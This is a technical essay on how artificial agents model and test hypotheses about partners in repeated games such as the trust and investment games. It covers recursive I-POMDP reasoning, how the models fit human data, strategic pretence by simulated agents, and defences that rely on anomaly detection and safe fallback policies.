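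These percentages are a poor guide to how often a robot would raise at least one false alarm during an interaction. A test that is right at 99% of time steps could still briefly reject a correct hypothesis in every interaction. The number in step 6 is also not an ordinary p-value. For a symmetrical bell curve, a ratio below 0.01 means a deviation of more than three standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.24%. The test is therefore less likely to reject at any one step than one using a p-value threshold of 0.01, but it runs again after every action. A designer could require several rejections in a row before the robot reacts.

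Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also used the 78 games with three kinds of partner that adapted to the other player: players that lead or follow a planned sequence, decision trees, and small neural networks. The test usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones.

The test can miss a wrong hypothesis because it uses only the behaviour that happens to occur during the interaction. For example, a hypothesis may wrongly predict how a decision tree responds to a defection, but the test can't detect this if the observer never defects. When the observer acted at random, accuracy improved significantly, especially for decision trees. It remained relatively low for neural networks, partly because some of them were almost identical, though confusing those does little harm.

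If the observer fetches tools at random times, all three scores also miss the error with the partner that responds to tools, even after thousands of choices. The type λ = 0.5 gives both options a probability of 0.5 every time, so the first two scores are the same whatever the partner does. The third depends on the numbers of As and Bs, which are about equal, as the type predicts.

A designer can fix this with a fourth score that compares frequencies separately for choices with and without a tool. If the partner flipped a coin, the chance of five Bs in five choices with a tool and no Bs in five without would be about one in a thousand. But the designer has to think of splitting the record this way. Trying dozens of splits will also produce some suspicious patterns by chance, so the designer has to test any new hypothesis on later choices.

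The test also assumes that the partner's behaviour depends only on things the observer can see or work out. A partner that deliberately imitates a listed type will pass for as long as the imitation lasts.

### When to fall back on a safe policy

After rejecting a hypothesis, the agent still has to decide what to do next. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest constructing another hypothesis or using a default such as a *maximin* policy, which assumes the partner will act in the worst possible way for the agent and therefore always plays safe in the trust game.

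Falling back to safe play makes sense when a wrong prediction could lose more than caution does, and the agent has either rejected all its hypotheses or found that a learning model clearly predicts better than they do. If mistakes do little harm, the agent should keep interacting to collect data for the learning model. To get back to normal planning, an agent that is playing safe can run occasional tests, with a small limit on their total losses, until a hypothesis has predicted the other agent's new choices well.

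| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The belief is near 100%, but a simple learning model predicts better | The true type is missing | Add a type that reacts to whatever the learning model uses; keep the learning model on the list |
| The agent repeats an action that keeps failing, and its belief doesn't change | Critical type space | Try a different action, add a learning model, and use the safe policy if there is still no progress |
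| Every type's probability drops to zero | Types that rule out actions, or a partner that changes type | Give every action a small probability and allow for switching |
| Predictions were good and suddenly become bad | The partner has changed type, or is reacting to something new | Look for a trigger first, then allow for switching or use a change-point detector |
| Predictions stay slightly wrong however much data arrives | The true parameter value lies between grid points | Use a finer grid or a continuous parameter |
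| Loss is low with correct parameters but high with estimated ones | Poor parameter estimates | Change the estimator or test more parameter values |
| The agent knows the partner's type but still earns less than with another prior | Early moves pushed the partner into a bad habit | Plan further ahead and compare priors in simulation |
| The agent identifies the type correctly, but its learned response suits no individual partner | Type confounding | Reweight the training data by individual, or split the type |
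| The online test rejects every hypothesis, and mistakes are dangerous | Unfamiliar behaviour | Switch to the safe policy until a new hypothesis predicts later actions well |

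## Partners who reason about being observed

If the observer treats one of the listed types better than the others, a partner has a reason to imitate that type. Tests of whether the observer's model is wrong won't detect the imitation.

In the trust game, A gives the partner 6 and the observer 0, B gives each of them 4, and safe play gives the partner 2 and the observer 3. After one B, with three rounds left, the observer did slightly better by trusting the partner until the first A than by playing safe, but only if the partner treated every round separately.

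Suppose instead that the partner is selfish, looks ahead and knows the observer's plan. If it plays A at once, it earns 6, then 2 in each of two safe rounds, for a total of 10. If it plays B, B, A, it earns 4 + 4 + 6 = 14. The observer then gets 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, instead of the 9 it would get by playing safe in every round.

The observer also learns almost nothing from the final A. Its probability for the selfish type (λ = 0) rises only from 0.2% to 1%, because it attributes the A to an altruist's slip or to a partner with λ = 0.5. It would still expect a B in the next round with probability 0.71. Every type it considers maximises the current round's payoff, so none of its hypotheses gives a selfish partner a reason to pick B.

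### Hypotheses that include the partner's beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes planning by an agent that can't see the full state of its environment and has to act on a belief about it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) extended it to the *interactive* POMDP, or I-POMDP, in which the hidden state also includes what the other agent wants and believes. In the notation of Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, the observer keeps probabilities over pairs

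(s, θ), where θ = (ψ, b)

Here s is the physical state, ψ is the partner's persona (its utility function and abilities), and b is the partner's own belief, including its belief about the observer. After each action by the partner, the observer updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, as with ordinary types. It then updates b within each hypothesis, as the partner would have after seeing the observer's latest move.

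Ordinary type-based inference lacks this second update, which lets the observer plan actions for their effect on the partner's belief and recognise that the partner may be doing the same.

Beliefs about beliefs could nest forever, so the hierarchy needs a lowest level. A level −1 agent reacts to its situation without modelling anyone. A level 0 agent infers the preferences of a partner it takes to be level −1, as the observer in the trust game does. A level 1 agent plans around the inferences of a level 0 agent. A level k agent assumes its partner is at level k − 1. This numbering is one lower than in the limited-depth models described earlier, where level 0 was the agent without a strategy.

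The table applies this to the last three rounds of the trust game. For simplicity, observers at level 2 and above are certain that the partner is selfish.

| Level | Player | Plan | Payoff against the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Observer | Trust until the first A | 9.006 on average |
| 1 | Partner | B, B, A | 14 |
| 2 | Observer | Trust, trust, safe | 11 |
| 3 | Partner | B, then A | 12 |
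| 4 | Observer | Trust, safe, safe | 10 |
| 5 | Partner | A at once | 10 |
| 6 | Observer | Safe throughout | 9 |

Each player does best by being exactly one level above the other. A level 6 observer that meets the level 1 partner earns 9 points, when it could have earned 11. If it meets a real altruist, it earns an average of 1.57 points less than it would by trusting in every round.

The computation grows with each level of reasoning because every model of the partner contains the partner's models of the player. If each player's guilt can take one of three values, a level 0 player needs three models of its partner. At level 1, each of these contains three models of the player, which makes nine, and at level 2 there are 27. The player also has to compute what each model would do in every future it considers.

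### The ten-round trust game

The most thorough attempts to fit such models to people use an investment game. In each of ten rounds, an *investor* receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a *trustee*. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee chooses how much to return. If the investor sends everything and the trustee returns half, both end the round with 30.

If both players cared only about money and reasoned perfectly, the investor would never send anything. The trustee would keep everything in the tenth and last round, so the investor would send nothing then. The trustee would then have no reason to return anything in round nine, and so on back to the first round. Real investors send about half of their units on average.

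The models account for this by combining planning with the guilt formula introduced earlier, using a guilt parameter α of 0, 0.4 or 1. The *planning horizon* is the number of future rounds a player takes into account, and the *depth of reasoning* is the player's level in the hierarchy. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) rounds each choice to one of five investments or one of five shares to return. A round can then go 21 ways, since a trustee who receives nothing has nothing to return. Two rounds have 441 possible sequences, and seven rounds have 1.8 billion.

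They also prove that some levels are redundant in this game. A level 0 trustee believes its returns can't influence the investor, so it gains nothing from planning and acts like level −1. A level 1 investor, who expects to face a level 0 trustee, therefore acts exactly like a level 0 investor. By the same argument, new behaviour appears only at even levels for investors and odd levels for trustees.

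The players in these models infer far less about each other than the experimenter infers about them. The table lists the parameters of the model that Hula and colleagues published in 2018.

| Parameter | What it sets | Do players infer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Dislike of being ahead | Yes |
| Irritability | How readily a disappointing move leads to retaliation | Yes |
| Depth of reasoning | Level in the hierarchy | No, they assume one level below their own |
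| Planning horizon | Number of rounds considered | No |
| Choice consistency (β) | How reliably a player picks the better option | No |
| Investor's risk aversion | Value of money kept compared with money returned | No, the trustee assumes a fixed value |
| Initial belief about irritability | How irritable a player expects its partner to be | No |

In the 2015 model, players inferred only their partner's guilt and assumed that the partner had the same planning horizon as they did. So neither model contains a player who tries to infer whether a generous partner is planning far ahead, as the observer in the A/B example would need to do. Hula and colleagues (2015) described adding such inferences as radically harder than fitting the parameters from outside the game.

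### Classifying 195 pairs

In *Computational Phenotyping of Two-Person Interactions Reveals Differential Neural Response to Depth-of-Thought*, Xiang, Ray and colleagues (2012) fitted an early version of the model to 195 pairs of players, assuming that everyone considered only the current round and the next. They classified 102 investors as level 0, 49 as level 1 and 44 as level 2. The level 0 investors invested little throughout. The other two groups started with high investments and earned significantly more. The level 2 investors cut their investments towards the end, when the trustee had less reason to be generous.

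The average log-likelihood was −11.92 over ten choices, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.30 for the investment a person made, compared with 0.20 for guessing among five options. The model captured some of the variation in people's choices but left most of it unexplained.

Brain scans gave some independent support. Level 0 investors showed a response in the striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, when a repayment differed from the model's estimate of what they expected. Level 2 investors instead showed this response when their own investment differed from the model's estimate of what they thought the trustee expected.

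The distinction between level 0 and level 1 is doubtful, however, because the two should behave identically in this game. Hula and colleagues found that the 2012 analysis had treated level 0 investors as people who never learn about their trustee. The 102 investors are therefore better described as showing little sign of learning than as having a particular depth of reasoning.

Xiang and colleagues also found lower levels among investors whose trustees had borderline personality disorder, a condition that often disrupts relationships, than among investors with anonymous healthy trustees. They attribute the difference to the trustees. But the investors with healthy trustees were students at Caltech and Baylor College of Medicine, while the others had been matched to their trustees' socio-economic status, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the partner from differences between the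 investors.

### Longer horizons and known parameters

The 2015 method made longer horizons feasible by using the kind of tree search described earlier. With 10,000 simulations and a horizon of two, it ran 200 times faster than the earlier exhaustive calculation. Hula and colleagues could then compare horizons of 0, 2 and 7 rounds.

To check whether ten rounds are enough to estimate the parameters, they simulated 2,025 games with known values and tried to recover them. They recovered guilt very reliably and slightly overestimated the depth of trustees. The largest error occurred when investors with a horizon of 7 played trustees with a horizon of 2. The method often assigned these investors a horizon of 2, because looking further ahead gains nothing against an impulsive partner, so far-sighted investors act like short-sighted ones. Since the model itself generated the data, the test shows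 how well the parameters can be estimated from ten rounds if people play as the model assumes.

Some simulated partners also deceived others without being programmed to. A level 1 trustee with α = 0.4 and a horizon of 7 returned more than a fair share at first and exploited the investor later. A level 0 investor believed almost until the end that this trustee had high guilt. A level 2 investor with the same horizon remained unsure and reduced its investments sooner.

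The same trustee exploited a level 2 investor for almost the entire game when the investor had a horizon of only 2, so depth of reasoning alone didn't protect the investor. A likely reason is that this investor assumes its partner is equally short-sighted, and a short-sighted exploiter would have revealed itself earlier. In the simulations, trustees with a horizon of 2 did tend to exploit too soon and built up much less trust.

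### Adding risk aversion and irritation

The 2015 model overestimated by about 30% how much investors sent to trustees with borderline personality disorder. It also missed sudden breakdowns, where an investor sends nothing after one bad return. The 2018 model therefore lets investors value money they keep differently from money returned to them, and lets both players become irritated.

Irritation shifts a player by degrees between two ways of playing. It rises when a partner's move is worse than expected, by an amount set by the player's irritability, and falls when a move is better than expected. An irritated player stops planning, feels no guilt and ignores what it has learned about the partner. The original I-POMDP ruled out such effects because it didn't allow one agent's actions to change another's preferences directly.

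In one simulated game, an investor received a poor return in round 2 and retaliated in round 3. A trustee that knew investors could be irritable took this as a warning and returned more than expected in round 4, after which the investor resumed cooperating. A trustee that didn't know this failed to respond in the same way, and investments stayed low for the rest of the game.

Adding risk aversion and irritation to the model raised the typical probability it assigned to a player's actual choice to 0.43 for investors and 0.47 for trustees, in a sample of 93 pairs. Risk aversion accounted for most of the investors' improvement. The evidence for irritation is weaker, because the model now fits seven parameters to ten choices per person.

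Hula and colleagues compare models with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, in a version corrected for small samples. In this version, the penalty for the two irritation parameters is about 0.9 points per player. In the usual version it is 4.6, which is more than the improvement in fit from adding them (about 2.6 points for investors and 3.8 for trustees). A likelihood ratio test, which doesn't use this penalty, favours including irritation, with p = 0.006 for investors and a far smaller value for trustees.

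### Guilt or foresight

Suppose a trustee has just received 60 units. If it returns half, its utility is 30. If it keeps everything, its utility is 60·(1 − α), because it is 60 ahead of the investor. A trustee that considers only this round therefore returns half if α is above 0.5 and keeps everything if α is below 0.5.

Now suppose that three rounds are left and the investor will keep sending 20 until the trustee fails to return half. A trustee with α = 0.4 gets 36 if it keeps everything at once and 30 + 30 + 36 = 96 if it waits until the last round. It therefore behaves like a trustee with α = 1 for two rounds:

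| Trustee | First round | Second round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| High guilt (α = 1) | Half | Half | Half |
| Low guilt (α = 0.4), plans ahead | Half | Half | Nothing |
| Low guilt (α = 0.4), doesn't plan | Nothing | – | – |

An experimenter who assumes that trustees don't plan will conclude that a trustee's guilt parameter α is above 0.5 the first time the trustee returns half, but one who allows for long planning will learn almost nothing about guilt from the first two rounds. An estimate of α, or of an altruism level λ, is therefore only as reliable as the assumed planning horizon, unless the data include choices with no later rounds to plan for.

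Other motives create the same problem. When Hula and colleagues added risk aversion and irritation to their model, a previously found difference in investors' planning horizons was no longer significant. Trustees with borderline personality disorder still had lower guilt on average (0.32 against 0.49), but the p-value was 0.04 before any correction for multiple comparisons.

*Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust* (Reiter, Hula and colleagues, 2023) applied the 2018 model to 570 people aged 14 to 25, who played against a computer they believed to be a person. Investments rose over about 18 months. Of the model's seven parameters, only risk aversion changed significantly with age. In a model without this parameter, something else, such as guilt or longer planning, would have had to account for the increase. Reiter and colleagues also checked their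 interpretation against a gambling task. The parameter's link with age remained after they accounted for willingness to gamble, so their explanation has more support than model fit alone.

### Hiding preferences and discounting signals

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) studies pretence in a three-stage market. A buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller sees this choice and how far the buyer was from each fruit, infers which one the buyer prefers, and sets prices. The buyer then buys one of the two fruits.

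Suppose the apple is worth 6 to the buyer and is 5.5 steps away, while the orange is worth 4 and is 4.5 steps away. Each step reduces the buyer's payoff by 1. The seller charges 6 for the fruit it thinks the buyer prefers and 4 for the other. An honest buyer walks to the apple and gains 0.5, then pays full value for either fruit, so the total stays at 0.5. A buyer who walks to the orange loses 0.5 but can then buy the apple for 4, for a total of 1.5.

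A buyer with a strong preference earns less by pretending than by choosing honestly. With values of 9 and 1, the honest buyer earns 6.5 in total and the pretender earns 1.5. A choice is therefore still good evidence about a partner's preferences when the partner would lose more by faking it than they would gain from the observer's false belief.

In their simulations, Alon and colleagues gave the buyers no special reward for deception. Buyers that could model the seller's inference still distorted their choices, so their actions revealed less about their preferences, as measured by mutual information. Sellers that reasoned one level higher than these buyers reinterpreted or disregarded the choices.

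The 2024 study by Alon and colleagues shows how such a partner can exploit Bayes' rule. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, and both get nothing if the receiver rejects the offer. The receiver considers three types of sender, two that want money and one that makes random offers. It rejects low offers from the first two types to get better ones, but accepts any offer from a random sender, because rejecting can't change later offers.

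A level 1 sender therefore pretends to be random. It makes a high first offer, which a self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make, and then offers much less. In the simulations, the receiver believed throughout that the sender was random, and the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

Suppose eleven offers of 0.2 or less follow the first. If the offers were random, the chance of this would be less than one in a million. Bayes' rule doesn't account for how unusual this pattern is, because every sequence of twelve offers is equally probable under the random type.

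Alon and colleagues argue that an agent in the hierarchy can't correctly infer the intentions of a deeper one, since all its hypotheses describe shallower agents. It can still notice that the behaviour differs from what it expects. They add an anomaly detector and a policy that ignores the agent's current belief once the detector flags an anomaly. The agent may, for example, leave the game even though this lowers its own reward, so the opponent gains less from deceiving it. They report more equal outcomes and less exploitation, both in this game and in a zero-sum game. A deeper opponent can also plan around the detector, but it then has less freedom to exploit the agent.

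In the simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024), overly cautious agents came to believe that an honest partner was trying to trick them, and lost rewards as a result.

### Finding an adversary within a team

In ad hoc teamwork, one teammate may be working against the others. In *Task-based ad-hoc teamwork with adversary*, Shafipour and Fallah extend the foraging estimator that tests its candidates when a partner completes a task. Their version, OEATA-A, adds a suspicion counter for each teammate. Whenever anyone completes a task, the learning agent sums the success scores of each teammate's candidates. If a teammate's sum is zero, the agent raises that teammate's counter by one. It treats any teammate with a counter above zero as an adversary.

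Shafipour and Fallah tested OEATA-A on a 20 × 20 grid with the learning agent, five ordinary teammates and one adversary that surrounded items to keep the others away. Over 100 runs per setting, OEATA-A identified the adversary significantly better than a particle filter did, and its teams finished sooner. They write that the error converges to zero, but their plots show the errors for the adversary on an axis that runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

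The rule as they describe it also seems to make the agent suspect its teammates too readily. All scores start at zero, so when one teammate completes the first task, the others' totals are still zero and the rule tells the agent to suspect them all. The paper mentions no way for a counter to go down. The agent would be unable to tell a slow but honest robot from a saboteur.

The adversary in this test didn't pretend to cooperate. It had no model of its teammates and treated them as obstacles, so the results are evidence about open obstruction rather than deception. An adversary that knew the rule could collect a few items in the expected way before blocking others.

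### Defences

The observer can add a strategic type to its list without recursive reasoning, because "play B until the last round, then A" is a short program. Suppose the observer gives this type a probability of 10% when three rounds are left and divides the other 90% among the existing types in proportion to its old belief. If the partner then picks B twice, the probability of the strategic type rises to 17%, because that type always picks B in these two rounds, while the other types together have only a 54% chance of doing so. Trusting in the last round is then worth 2.72, which is less than playing safe. The observer's best plan is therefore to trust for the first two rounds, as long as the partner picks B, and play safe in the last. This plan earns 9.07 on average, slightly more than playing safe throughout.

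The plan works only while the partner doesn't expect it. A partner that foresees the safe last round will take A in the second, and the observer's average drops to 8.67. A designer should therefore include versions of the partner that defect at different times. For human partners, a few levels of reasoning are probably enough. Hula and colleagues cite an average of about 1.5 steps in earlier experiments, and in the 2018 study, levels above 4 produced no qualitatively new behaviour in the trust game.

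An observer learns more from seeing how the partner acts when the stakes or the horizon change than from more rounds of the same kind. Suppose payoffs are five times as large in the first of the three rounds only. The selfish planner now earns 30 + 2 + 2 = 34 by taking A at once and 20 + 4 + 6 = 30 by pretending, so it takes A and reveals that it is selfish. An altruist with λ = 1 still prefers B. This works only if the stakes are more than three times as high as in later rounds, so the observer must risk a large loss to get the information. It is safer to look for such choices in the partner's past dealings with others.

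A known last round also reveals motives, but the observer may be better off if the partner doesn't know when the interaction will end. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability q, and the observer trusts the partner until it first picks A. If q is above 0.5, a selfish partner does best by always picking B. The observer then gets the choices it wants without learning the partner's motives, and its estimate of λ is little help in predicting what the partner would do in a final round.

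An observer can limit its losses without any theory of the partner. A pretender has to keep picking B to be trusted, so with n rounds left, an observer that trusts it until the first A gets 4(n − 1) points, compared with 3n from safe play. The observer therefore ends up one point behind safe play when n is 3, level when n is 4, and ahead when n is 5 or more.

This is true only if the last round isn't worth much more than the earlier ones. If its payoffs are five times as large, a betrayal in that round loses the observer 15 points. An observer that may never fall more than 3 points behind safe play could then trust its partner only if it was already at least 12 points ahead. Building that lead takes twelve Bs at normal stakes.
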